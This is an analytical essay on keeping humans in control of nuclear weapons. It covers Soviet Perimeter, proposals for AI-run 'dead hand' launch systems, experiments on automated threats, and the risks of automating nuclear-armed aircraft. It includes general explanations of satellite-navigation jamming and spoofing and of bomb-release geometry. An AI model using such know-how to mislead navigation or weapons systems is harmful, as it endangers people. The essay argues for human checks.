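**Independent information** has to come from a different source than the warning or recommendation. A second screen is not independent if the same software processes the data for both screens, because a single fault could make both wrong.

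A person has **authority to refuse** if their refusal affects at least the weapon in question and they do not expect to be punished for an honest mistake. They do not need a veto over the whole attack. Petrov could not have stopped Soviet leaders from ordering a launch, but his job allowed him to report that the warning was false.

**Training** is probably the easiest condition to overlook. If every order in an exercise is valid, the correct response is always to carry it out, and the crew gets no practice in noticing that something is wrong. Crews may practise rejecting messages that fail authentication, but an order based on a false warning passes that check. A more useful exercise would begin with a genuine order and then, halfway through the releases, introduce a trustworthy report that the warning was a mistake. Examiners would mark crews down for continuing after such a report, and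 also for stopping in response to a plainly unreliable one.

This could make crews hesitate over valid orders, or let an enemy stop an attack by sending false reports. Exercises would therefore have to teach crews which sources can justify a halt, and the services would have to measure wrongful refusals as well as wrongful releases. Some loss of reliability seems unavoidable, because a crew that is able to refuse orders may refuse a valid one.

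People at different points in the chain of command meet these conditions to very different degrees. The last row of the table covers the strict procedure for uncrewed aircraft, which no state is known to use.

| Person | Time | Independent information | Authority to refuse | Training to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Under ten minutes if missiles are coming, otherwise potentially days | Advisers, several kinds of sensor, contact with other governments | Complete | Little public evidence |
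| Silo crew | Minutes | Almost none about the warning or target | Must refuse clearly illegal orders, otherwise expected to obey | Known tests concentrate on carrying out valid orders |
| Bomber crew | Often hours after take-off | Some, if contact with commanders holds | Same as silo crew | Probably similar |
| Remote operator | Could be hours | Could include current intelligence on each target | Refusal would keep that weapon locked | Would have to be built in |

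The president comes closest to making a real decision, except when missiles seem to be on the way. Then there is little time, and the president may have only the warning system's output and an AI-written summary to go on. Advisers help only if they have looked at information from other sources. It would also be sensible for them to ask an AI system the same question several times in different words, which would at least show whether its advice changes with the wording.

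A silo crew's command is mainly a check that the order is genuine. This helps against a forged order or a rogue officer, but it is hardly a judgment about whether to attack. The crew could judge that better if it received a short statement of how the warning was confirmed and any later news that contradicted it, though it would still depend on headquarters for the truth.

A remote operator could be in a better position to decide than a silo or bomber crew, because the operator can have more communications, more colleagues and more recent intelligence. But the remote operator's command could also be the least meaningful of the three, because if one AI system picks the target, writes the intelligence summary and highlights the button, two operators in separate buildings will probably both press it.

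## The case for automating release, and the replies

If a launch crew's command is often little more than a check that the order is genuine, a government might ask why it should accept the delay and the chance of failure that the crew adds. An enemy could kill the national leaders or cut them off from their forces before they gave an order, or destroy the weapons while people were still deliberating. Even if both survived, the enemy might doubt that people would retaliate when doing so would save nobody and would probably bring a second attack, and a machine that retaliated regardless would remove that doubt.

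A system meant to retaliate after a country's leaders are killed needs a different design from one meant to launch missiles before they are destroyed. The first can wait for nuclear explosions to confirm the attack, as long as some missiles survive. The second has to launch on warning, before anything has exploded, so it has to rely on the kind of sensor report that Petrov rejected. Soviet engineers built Perimeter to wait for explosions, while the best-known American proposal would act on warning.

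### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Their radars could not detect missiles early enough, and they expected many of their own missiles to survive in hardened silos. They chose to retaliate after an attack had landed, which would work only if somebody could still send the order. Perimeter was a backup for sending it. On Podvig's account, a launch would have gone roughly as follows:

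1. In peacetime, the launch system is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. Sensors report an attack. The leaders confer and can send a preliminary command, which launches nothing. It opens the channels for a launch order and authorises a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions.
3. The General Staff waits for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders are still alive, they then decide whether to retaliate, and may decide not to.
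4. If nobody can reach them, the reserve post has to establish that nuclear weapons have exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post are gone.
5. The post issues the launch order and sends up command missiles, rockets that carry radio transmitters.
6. The command missiles transmit the order directly to the surviving missiles in their silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

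The Soviet military tested the last steps on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how a radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command missile at a test site. That missile relayed it from space to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which launched towards Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). In an interview quoted by Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a retired general who helped run Russia's missile forces in the 1990s later said that Russia had modernised Perimeter.

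The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make leaders less hasty. They can send the preliminary command on an uncertain warning because the command doesn't launch anything. If they believe retaliation is assured, they also have less reason to launch before the first explosion.

### How automatic it was

Sources disagree about who, if anyone, made the last decision. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated, with electronic devices forming the launch order once they detected explosions and a break in communications. Other accounts say that people in a bunker made the decision. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers, while a magazine article summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button.

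Two Soviet insiders contradicted each other in interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system, so nobody needed to push a button. He said it was off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in 1993 that his team had designed this automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized".

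A 1985 memo published in Podvig (2006), *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, supports Surikov. In it, the head of the Communist Party's military industry department complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had not received enough attention. The official would hardly have written this if the system already existed. Podvig concludes that the Soviet command system never operated in a fully automatic mode, though how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had is unknown. If their job was to check a list of conditions, they may have had little room to ask whether retaliation still made sense.

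Podvig also thinks that Blair confused the missiles' ability to launch without their silo crews with the largely separate question of whether a machine decides to retaliate. On this view, Perimeter left the authorising order to a few people but removed everyone from the release of individual weapons. Even on this most reassuring account, Perimeter breaks the per-weapon rule, because one decision in a bunker could launch every surviving missile the system could reach.

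### Lowther and McGiffin's American version

Two deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed an American equivalent in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that the United States built its command system for an age when leaders had time to react. A hypersonic cruise missile might give them only six minutes, a fifth of what an intercontinental missile allows. Stealthy cruise missiles flying low on indirect routes might reach command centres without warning. If an enemy believed that a surprise attack could prevent an American response, deterrence would fail.

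The worry predates these weapons. A 1968 history of the US bomber and missile command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles.

Lowther and McGiffin consider several remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting its silo missiles on trucks and trains. It could attack first if intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. It could place its own fast weapons near its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. Or it could build a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would approve responses to various attacks in advance, and the AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They stress that this goes well beyond a dead man's switch, because the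 system would itself assess the incoming attack.

They acknowledge that AI has numerous failures and that every option carries significant risk. An AI can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can learn nuclear war that way, so they expect a narrow system to be more feasible than one that learns. Their main concern is that current plans ignore the loss of time, rather than which remedy to choose. At one point they suggest that AI may be best at helping people detect an attack and match it to a planned option. This would leave the order to the president, but they doubt that it solves the problem if the president has at most six minutes.

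O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that the idea should remain "a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin renewed their call in War on the Rocks in 2024, under the title *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

In the full version, the president's advance decision has the same weakness as Devitt's advance directive, because the president cannot know beforehand whether the incoming missiles will be real.

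### Do automated threats work better?

The argument about credibility comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other must then swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether handing a nuclear threat to a computer has a similar effect. Their scenario uses the threat to support an invasion, whereas Perimeter was for retaliation. In 2030, Russia invades Estonia, and Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence confirm that this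 system is on.

In the experiment, the researchers asked two samples of the British public and one of MPs how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should help to cross it. Each member of the public saw one version of the threat, while the MPs saw both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross the line | Belief in accidental use |
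|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Up | No significant change | Up |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change, about 39% either way | Support down about 9 points | No significant change |

The second public sample read milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 article by Schwartz and Horowitz, reports a rise of over 13 points in the public's belief that Russia would carry out the threat. That figure probably comes from the second sample, since the article refers to more than 1,000 citizens. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

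The result for MPs matters most, because they are closest to real decisions, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Nine percentage points is about ten of the 117 MPs. MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, though they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. The researchers suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also compared both threats with a vague warning. On a seven-point scale, an explicit threat under Putin's control moved MPs 0.39 points further towards backing down than the vague warning did, and automating the threat added only 0.18.

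A real government would also have trouble proving that it had given up control. The participants learned from intelligence agencies that the system was on, but a real adversary would have to wonder whether the government was bluffing. States are very unlikely to share the software, and if automated threats work, states have a reason to fake them. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a partly believed claim could have some effect. The Soviet Union, however, gave up most of this benefit by keeping Perimeter secret, even from its own chief arms negotiator, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

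The experiments are therefore moderate evidence that an aggressor could gain something from automation. They provide little evidence about whether an automatic system would deter a surprise attack on a country's leaders, since a threat to retaliate for such an attack is already far more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose automating nuclear launch and recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their ability to retaliate.

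### Forces and leaders that survive

The most direct reply to Lowther and McGiffin is the first remedy they propose, a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. A cruise missile that can reach Washington in six minutes does not make a submarine hidden at sea more vulnerable. If enough weapons will survive, nobody has to decide on retaliation before the attack lands, so a machine that decides faster adds very little.

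One Soviet planning document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But Surikov, a Soviet insider, said that knowledgeable leaders preferred to strike first because they did not trust their missiles and communications to work after an attack. Protection therefore has to cover communication links and command posts as well as weapons.

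It also has to cover the people who can give the order. When a US president dies, authority passes to the vice president and then to others in a fixed order. Suppose five successors are in separate places, and each has a 50% chance of surviving and being able to reach the forces. The chance that at least one survives and can reach them is about 97% (1 − 0.5^5). If all five are in the capital, one warhead could kill them all, so a long list of successors helps only if some of them stay away from the others.

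A government can also let military commanders retaliate if they lose contact with the leadership. Blair described this arrangement, which the United States had from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, as America's own version of the doomsday machine. Delegation keeps a person in charge of the authorising order, but it increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. Blair wanted presidents to revoke it. Delegation is still safer than an automatic trigger in one important way, because a commander can notice that something about the situation makes no sense.

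In 2019 James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a different reply. He wanted the United States to replace "launch under attack" with "decide under attack", so that a president would not have to launch missiles on a warning that might be false. While missiles seemed to be on their way, the president could order that a particular option be carried out if nuclear weapons exploded on American territory. Surviving commanders would check whether this had happened, and crews would still command the releases. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the order would lapse.

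A conditional order is close to the Soviet preliminary command, without the automatic launch of missiles from their silos. Some or all of the silo missiles might be lost, but the United States could probably accept that because of its submarines. A conditional order is no help if the first sign of an attack is the explosion that kills the president, so it also requires a good system of succession.

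### The cost of a false trigger

An automatic release system is worthwhile only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a surprise attack on the leadership, and automation would halve it. The system would then prevent one war every 2,000 years on average. If a war started by mistake is about as bad, the system must trigger falsely less than once in 2,000 years. To establish this with 95% confidence from experience alone, engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false trigger.

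The requirement is especially hard to meet for a system that acts on warning. Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that American and Russian warning crews had three minutes to reach a preliminary conclusion about a possible attack, and that they did this practically every day because so many events look like missiles. An automatic system that judged one such event a day would have to mistake fewer than about one in 730,000 (365 × 2,000) for an attack.

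People have caught errors partly by comparing sources. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) explains that during those alarms, duty officers at several American command centres had two sets of displays, one with data directly from some of the sensors and the other with the central warning command's analysis of all of them. Software could make the same comparison, but designers would have to foresee every kind of disagreement and decide in advance which source to believe.

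A system that waits for explosions avoids most of these false alarms, and leaving it off in peacetime reduces the risk further. But a single bomb in the capital, from a terrorist group or an accident with the country's own weapon, could produce the light, the shock and the loss of contact at once, so several sensors would indicate an attack because of one explosion. A Soviet defence official told Podvig that leaders might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single explosion, presumably taking it for an accident. A programmer could set a higher threshold, but an enemy that learned the threshold could attack just below it.

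### Small or vulnerable arsenals

These replies are much weaker for a state with a few missiles and one main command centre. If each mobile launcher has a 15% chance of surviving, as in the Soviet estimate, and the losses are independent, a state with 20 launchers has a 96% chance of keeping at least one, but a state with five has only a 56% chance. The smaller state might lose all its weapons if it waits, and "decide under attack" fails because a conditional order is worthless if no weapon is left to carry it out.

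Succession is a stronger reply, because even a poor state can name deputies and keep them in separate places. But a dictator who fears a coup may prefer a machine to a deputy. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers its command system, though it does not specify whether people or software would carry out the strike.

The objection about false triggers applies to every state, but probably most strongly to a small one. A Perimeter-style system would not save a small state's missiles, because it waits until weapons have exploded. To save them, the machine would have to launch on warning, which is the most error-prone kind of trigger, and a small state is likely to have few radars and no warning satellites. It would also be launching against an enemy that could destroy it in reply. Such a state would do better to make its weapons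 harder to find, by moving them more often, putting some at sea or perhaps using uncrewed aircraft that can stay up longer than crewed ones. This may be expensive or technically out of reach. If it is, the military case for automation is real, and the main remaining reply is that a launch on a false alarm could lead to the state's destruction.

### Automating only the release command

A government could accept these objections and still propose a weaker form of automation. People would still give the authorising order, and software would then release every weapon in the chosen option with no further human act. The argument about false triggers does not defeat this proposal, because a faulty sensor cannot launch anything unless a leader believes it. But the proposal does not help if the leaders are dead, so its supporters have to rely on speed and reliability.

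Supporters of automated release have a fairly good case for a fast salvo from silos, since requiring separate commands from the crews would stop few mistaken releases. Software would not have to wait for the crews' separate votes, and it could launch missiles whose crews were dead.

The crews do provide a check on the order itself. If software obeys any message with the right codes, a thief, an insider or a programming fault could launch the whole force by producing one such message. Crews can be fooled too, but an order to start a nuclear war when there was no crisis would seem strange to them, and some would try to contact headquarters. Software would need an equally independent way to confirm the order.

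The military benefit is also small for a large arsenal. In Hayes's hypothetical example, crews receive and carry out an order 85% of the time, so 340 of 400 missiles would get a launch command. Automation that worked 99% of the time would raise this to 396. Another 56 missiles would hardly stop an enemy that 340 had failed to deter. A state with ten missiles would gain only one or two, though these might matter more to it. But ten missiles need only ten release commands, so automation would save little time.

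Automating release is hardest to defend for bombers and limited attacks, where hours may pass between releases and a fresh command for each weapon is most useful. Someone would have to send the software a message to halt it, and if the link failed just before a ceasefire, the software would continue through its list of releases.

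## Automating take-off, landing and navigation

The main objection to automated release is that a false warning could lead the system to start a war. This objection does not apply directly to automated take-off, landing and navigation if the autopilot has no connection to the bomb rack. But an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons can crash, get lost or alarm another government without releasing a weapon.

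### Taking off and landing without a pilot

Aircraft have been able to land automatically for decades. In August 1957 a US Navy jet landed on the carrier Antietam while its pilot kept his hands off the controls. Radar on the ship tracked the aircraft, a computer compared its position with the correct descent path, and a radio link sent corrections to the autopilot. Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s by following radio beams from the runway. In the newer method for carriers, the ship and the aircraft both receive satellite positioning signals, and the ship transmits its measurements to the aircraft. Most of the errors are the same at both ends and cancel out, so the aircraft can work out its position relative to the moving deck to well under a metre.

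Take-off is simpler to fly than landing. The software has to keep the aircraft on the centreline, check that the engines are delivering enough power, and raise the nose at the right speed. The difficult decision is whether to brake or continue if something fails during the take-off run, because above a certain speed the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway. Airline pilots still fly their own take-offs, but large surveillance drones such as the American Global Hawk have taken off and landed automatically since the 1990s.

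The US Navy has worked on uncrewed carrier aircraft since 2000. In 2013 its X-47B demonstrator landed twice on a carrier at sea. On another approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, broke off and flew to an airfield ashore. This was a good outcome for an unarmed test aircraft, but an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons might have arrived at a base without the guards or equipment to receive them.

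The current programme is the MQ-25A Stingray, a tanker that refuels other aircraft. It first flew on 25 April 2026, for about two hours. Dougherty (2026), in *Boeing, US Navy complete test flight of MQ-25A Stingray aircraft*, reports that it taxied, took off, flew and landed autonomously. Navy and Boeing operators still controlled it from a ground station and took it through a series of manoeuvres, according to Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation* (2026). Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026) describes the same division of work in July, when operators sent commands and the aircraft managed its own engine, guidance and flight controls.

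Both flights began at an ordinary airport in Illinois. The Navy cleared the aircraft for low-rate production in May, but The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* (2026) reports that initial service has slipped from 2026 to 2029. Automatic take-off and landing on a long, fixed runway is therefore a mature technology, while routine uncrewed operation from carriers is still some years away.

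### Fires on the ground

Nuclear-armed aircraft have a fairly bad record on and near runways. The best single list of accidents is Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a 1986 US Defense Nuclear Agency report that summarises 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

On 5 August 1950 a B-29 bomber took off from Fairfield-Suisun Air Force Base in California with a nuclear weapon aboard. Two propellers ran out of control and the landing gear would not retract properly. The aircraft crashed and burned as the crew tried to return. Firefighters worked for 12 to 15 minutes before an explosion. Nineteen people died in the crash and the blast. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) adds that the bomber came down near a trailer camp that housed 200 service families, and that another 60 people were hurt. It attributes the blast to ordinary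 500-pound bombs, while Reese attributes it to the conventional explosive in the nuclear weapon. The bomber carried the weapon without its capsule of nuclear material, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

On 31 January 1958, a B-47 carrying a nuclear weapon in "strike configuration", ready for use, was practising a take-off during an alert exercise. It had reached only about 30 knots when part of a rear wheel failed. The tail hit the runway, a fuel tank split, and the aircraft burned for seven hours. Firefighters left after ten minutes, the time allowed before the explosive might go off. It did not, but the bomb's plutonium melted and contaminated the area around the fire. The Pentagon's summary gave the location only as an "overseas base", but Unredacted's *Air Force Chief of Staff Said Bomber Conflagration in Morocco Involved Nukes* (2013) places it at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and records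 that the whole base had to evacuate.

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 was taxiing behind another bomber at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. The other aircraft's jet blast, the icy surface, and the power that the B-58's crew applied in the turn combined to push it off the taxiway. It hit a concrete box and caught fire, and the navigator died after ejecting. Reese writes that parts of "the nuclear weapon" burned, but the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* reports five weapons aboard. Five is probably right, because Reese was condensing the Pentagon's material.

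In all three cases the dangers were fire, explosion of the conventional charge, scattered plutonium and loss of the weapon. None came close to an attack that nobody had ordered. Plutonium is mainly dangerous when inhaled as dust, and Reese advises people several miles downwind to shelter indoors until the cloud has passed.

Bombs with the plutonium sealed inside later replaced those with removable capsules. The National Security Archive quotes an early warning from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that a crash could then scatter plutonium widely enough to require evacuation. With a sealed weapon, the Fairfield-Suisun crash could therefore have contaminated the trailer camp. A second design change reduces this risk. Reese describes a newer explosive that does not go off on impact or in a fire.

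One accident is a partial exception to the rule that runway accidents do not release weapons. On 22 May 1957 a B-36 was coming in to land at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico when its bomb fell through the closed bomb bay doors from 1,700 feet. The bomb's conventional explosive blew a crater 25 feet across. A crew member had been removing the pin that locked the bomb in place. This was standard practice for take-off and landing at the time, so that the crew could drop the bomb in an emergency. Later bomb racks have a lock that stays shut during take-off and landing.

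Crews in trouble have sometimes dropped nuclear weapons to save the aircraft. In July 1957, the crew of a transport that lost engine power off the US east coast dropped two, and nobody found them. A programmer writing emergency rules for an automatic aircraft might well include the same option, since a lighter aircraft is easier to land. If the software then dropped an unarmed bomb, it would leave a nuclear weapon in a place no person chose, even though the drop wouldn't be an attack. Software that flies the aircraft should therefore have no means of opening the bomb rack.

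### How an aircraft knows where it is

An autopilot is a feedback loop. It compares the aircraft's measured height, speed and direction with the desired values, moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times a second. This works very well as long as the measurements are accurate. The difficult part of navigation is therefore measuring position, and there are four main ways to do it.

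**Inertial navigation** needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes track which way the aircraft is pointing, and accelerometers measure its acceleration. A computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then the velocities to get position. The same sums make small measurement errors grow. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½bt² after time t, so an error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the position out by about 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. On longer flights, the position error grows more nearly in proportion to time. A good aircraft system drifts by very roughly one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour, so it could be 18 kilometres out after a ten-hour flight.

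**Star navigation** corrects this drift. A telescope measures the angles to known stars, and a computer combines them with the time from an accurate clock and the direction of straight down. An angle error of one sixtieth of a degree shifts the calculated position by one nautical mile. An enemy cannot jam this method, but clouds can hide the stars from a low-flying aircraft.

In **terrain matching**, the aircraft measures the height of the ground below by radar and compares it with a stored map. This works well over hills but is useless over the sea. The radar beam may also help an enemy detect the aircraft.

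**Satellite positioning** is the most accurate navigation method and the easiest to disrupt. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. It needs signals from at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A clock error of one millionth of a second would put a distance out by 300 metres. Modern receivers are normally accurate to a few metres.

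Military aircraft combine several of these methods. The inertial system continuously updates the position estimate, and the other methods correct it when they are available. A submerged submarine cannot receive satellite signals, so it depends heavily on its inertial system.

### Jamming and false satellite signals

Jamming drowns out a satellite signal with noise. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and signal strength falls with the square of distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres away is 1,000 times closer, so a signal of the same power arrives a million times stronger. A small transmitter can therefore block reception over a large area. Hruby and Miller describe the technology as cheap and simple.

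A jammed receiver shows that it has lost the signal, and the aircraft can go back to inertial navigation. Spoofing, the sending of false signals, is more dangerous because the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. Hruby and Miller note that false coordinates can change a drone's flight path. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, though an enemy can still jam them.

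Comparing the satellite position with the inertial one catches crude deception. An inertial system that drifts by one nautical mile an hour moves only about 30 metres off in a minute, so if the satellite position jumps by 5 kilometres in that minute, the computer should reject it. A slow shift is harder to tell apart from ordinary drift, so the comparison only limits the deception to roughly the inertial system's error, which is small after an hour and considerable after a day.

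Interference also affects landings. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in 2024 because approaches there relied on satellite positioning and interference had forced aircraft to return to Helsinki. A nuclear-armed aircraft that depended on satellite signals to land might have far fewer places to go, especially if an enemy had attacked other airfields.

Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that planning and controlling a route without satellite positioning was still a challenge for autonomous systems. Following a fixed route without it is much easier, and bombers and ballistic missiles did this for decades. The task becomes difficult when software also has to choose a new route while its position is uncertain.

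### Straying, and seeming to attack

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 sent to collect air samples near the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory. The pilot was navigating by the stars, which the northern lights had made hard to see. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the U-2, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. The next day, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

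The U-2 was unarmed, but this did little to reduce the alarm because nobody on the ground could see inside it. A border crossing by an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons would be more alarming if the other side knew or guessed what was aboard.

A crew doesn't reliably prevent such errors. The South Korean airliner that the Soviet Union shot down in 1983 had two pilots and a flight engineer. The international inquiry concluded that they had probably left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading, instead of following the inertial system's route, and had failed to notice for more than five hours. The autopilot worked as set. But a person can use a clue that nobody foresaw. The U-2 pilot worked out that something was wrong partly because his radio was picking up Russian music, and he turned away from the signal.

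The simplest protection against straying across a border is to stay far from it. An inertial system drifting steadily towards the border at one nautical mile an hour would take about 54 hours to build up an error of 100 kilometres. A margin of that size is ample for a crewed bomber but not for an uncrewed aircraft that stays up for several days, unless it can correct its position in flight.

The margin does less to prevent misunderstanding. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in under seven minutes. If it turns towards the border to avoid a storm, the officers watching on radar have those few minutes to decide whether an attack has begun, and they cannot see why the software changed course. If a pilot were aboard, they could ask over the radio, and the pilot could explain and turn back. With nobody aboard, they have to contact the operators some other way, and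 the operators may not know why the aircraft turned.

Evasive routing makes this worse. Software that steers around radars and missile batteries will tend to choose the approaches that defenders watch least. Defenders would expect an attacker to use those same approaches, so the safest route for the aircraft can also be the most provocative.

### Where navigation becomes targeting

Steering and targeting may use the same position data, although planners usually treat them as separate jobs. If an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second drops an unguided bomb from 10 kilometres up, the bomb falls for about 45 seconds and travels forward about 11 kilometres, ignoring air resistance. The aircraft therefore has to release it about 11 kilometres before the target, and the computer times the release using the aircraft's position and speed. If the position is wrong by 2 kilometres, the bomb lands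 about 2 kilometres off target.

If the aircraft's calculated position were wrong, the bomb might explode over the town beside the target airfield, even if the operators had named the right airfield, both had consented, every code had matched, and nobody had changed the target in the mission file. A missile that takes its starting position from the aircraft can inherit the same error unless it can correct its position after release.

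If software sends the final release signal when the aircraft reaches a set point, as US criteria allow in some cases, a false position can also make it send that signal early or in the wrong place.

The U.S. Air Force's nuclear software criteria provide a usable way to distinguish navigation software that affects weapon release from software that only flies the aircraft. They cover any program that handles data to target, prearm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, and any program that exchanges data with one of these. The criteria don't list navigation by name, but a navigation program that supplies the position for a bomb's release point handles targeting data. In 2022 the Air Force also added requirements for validating navigation. A program that only brings the aircraft home would not be covered if engineers kept it separate from the programs that handle weapon data.

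Designers could keep steering separate from weapon release by calculating the release point from a position that the steering system cannot alter. An operator could also confirm the position against something independent, such as a radar image of a known bridge, shortly before each release command. This would add perhaps a minute and catch most large errors.

### A four-part test

Calling a function non-critical because it does not select or attack a target leaves out most of the dangers above. A better test asks whether a failure of the function could:

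- cause a detonation, either nuclear or of the conventional explosive
- choose or alter a target
- lose custody of the weapon, because it burns, falls off or ends up in someone else's hands
- look like an attack to another state.

The table applies this to an aircraft with its weapons still aboard.

| Function | Detonation? | Target? | Custody? | Looks like an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Conventional explosive, in a crash or fire | No | Yes | Rarely for one aircraft, possibly for a whole fleet in a crisis |
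| Landing | Same as take-off | No | Yes, including by landing in the wrong place | Very unlikely |
| Routine navigation | Only through a crash | Yes, if the position feeds the aim point | Yes | Yes, near a border |
| Evasive routing | Only through a crash, which low flying makes more likely | Yes, for the same reason, or if the software may swap targets to suit the route | Yes | Yes, and more easily than any other function here |
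| Return to base | Through a crash on the way or on landing | No, if release is locked out | Yes, if the aircraft goes to a false "home" | Unlikely, unless the way home passes near a border |

None of these functions passes all four parts of the test when automated, and none would pass with a pilot in charge either, since crews caused or suffered every accident described above. The test is therefore most useful for identifying which failures a government has to compare between a crew and a machine.

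It also covers a kind of failure that the four US surety standards do not. An uncrewed bomber could meet all four, with every weapon locked and intact, while flying towards another country's capital because of a navigation fault.

Take-off and landing are the best candidates for automation because their failures are local and they don't involve choosing a target. A government could reasonably automate them if the software couldn't control the bomb rack and firefighters were ready. Routine navigation is acceptable on stricter conditions: a wide margin from borders, at least two independent ways of finding position, and a separate check before weapon release. Evasive routing is hard to classify as a platform function. If software may choose the route, people should at least approve in advance the areas the aircraft may enter, and a human should decide on any change that brings it closer to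 another state's territory.

Automated return to base depends on the aircraft knowing where the base is, so it can be dangerous even though it takes the weapon away from the enemy. In Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, a senior US defence official remarks that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to. Iran's capture of an American drone in 2011 suggests that having a pilot aboard is an advantage in this respect.

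### Would automation prevent accidents?

The case for automation is that pilots get tired, misread instruments and lose concentration, and software doesn't. Horowitz and colleagues point to commercial airliners, where automation has improved safety. Some American F-16s have software that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and the Air Force credits the software with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

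Reese's list gives some idea of how much this would have helped nuclear-armed aircraft. Twenty-seven of the 32 accidents clearly involved aircraft:

| When the accident happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Taxiing, take-off, approach or landing | 10 |
| Parked, refuelling or being moved | 4 |
| Otherwise in flight | 13 |

Of the ten accidents in the first row, four began with failed equipment or a fire, such as the cracked wheel at Sidi Slimane or the tyre that burst on a B-47 leaving Homestead in Florida in 1957. Automatic landing would not have prevented these failures. The crew's handling of the aircraft contributed to the accident at Bunker Hill, and another was the bomb that fell at Kirtland. The summaries give no cause for the other four. Even if pilot error caused all four, better flying would have prevented at most five of the ten.

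This is weak evidence, because the summaries are short and the Center for Defense Information called them incomplete, uneven and vague. They also leave out some frightening events. According to TWZ's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe*, a B-52 carrying twelve nuclear weapons burned for hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 15 September 1980. The summaries include a missile explosion four days later but not this fire.

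The list also omits the number of flights that ended safely, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from it, and it doesn't reliably capture accidents that crews prevented or made less severe. In 1961, when a B-52 ran out of fuel over California, its commander stayed aboard after the others had bailed out and steered the plane away from a populated area. Software could have done this only if a programmer had anticipated the situation and supplied a map of where people lived.

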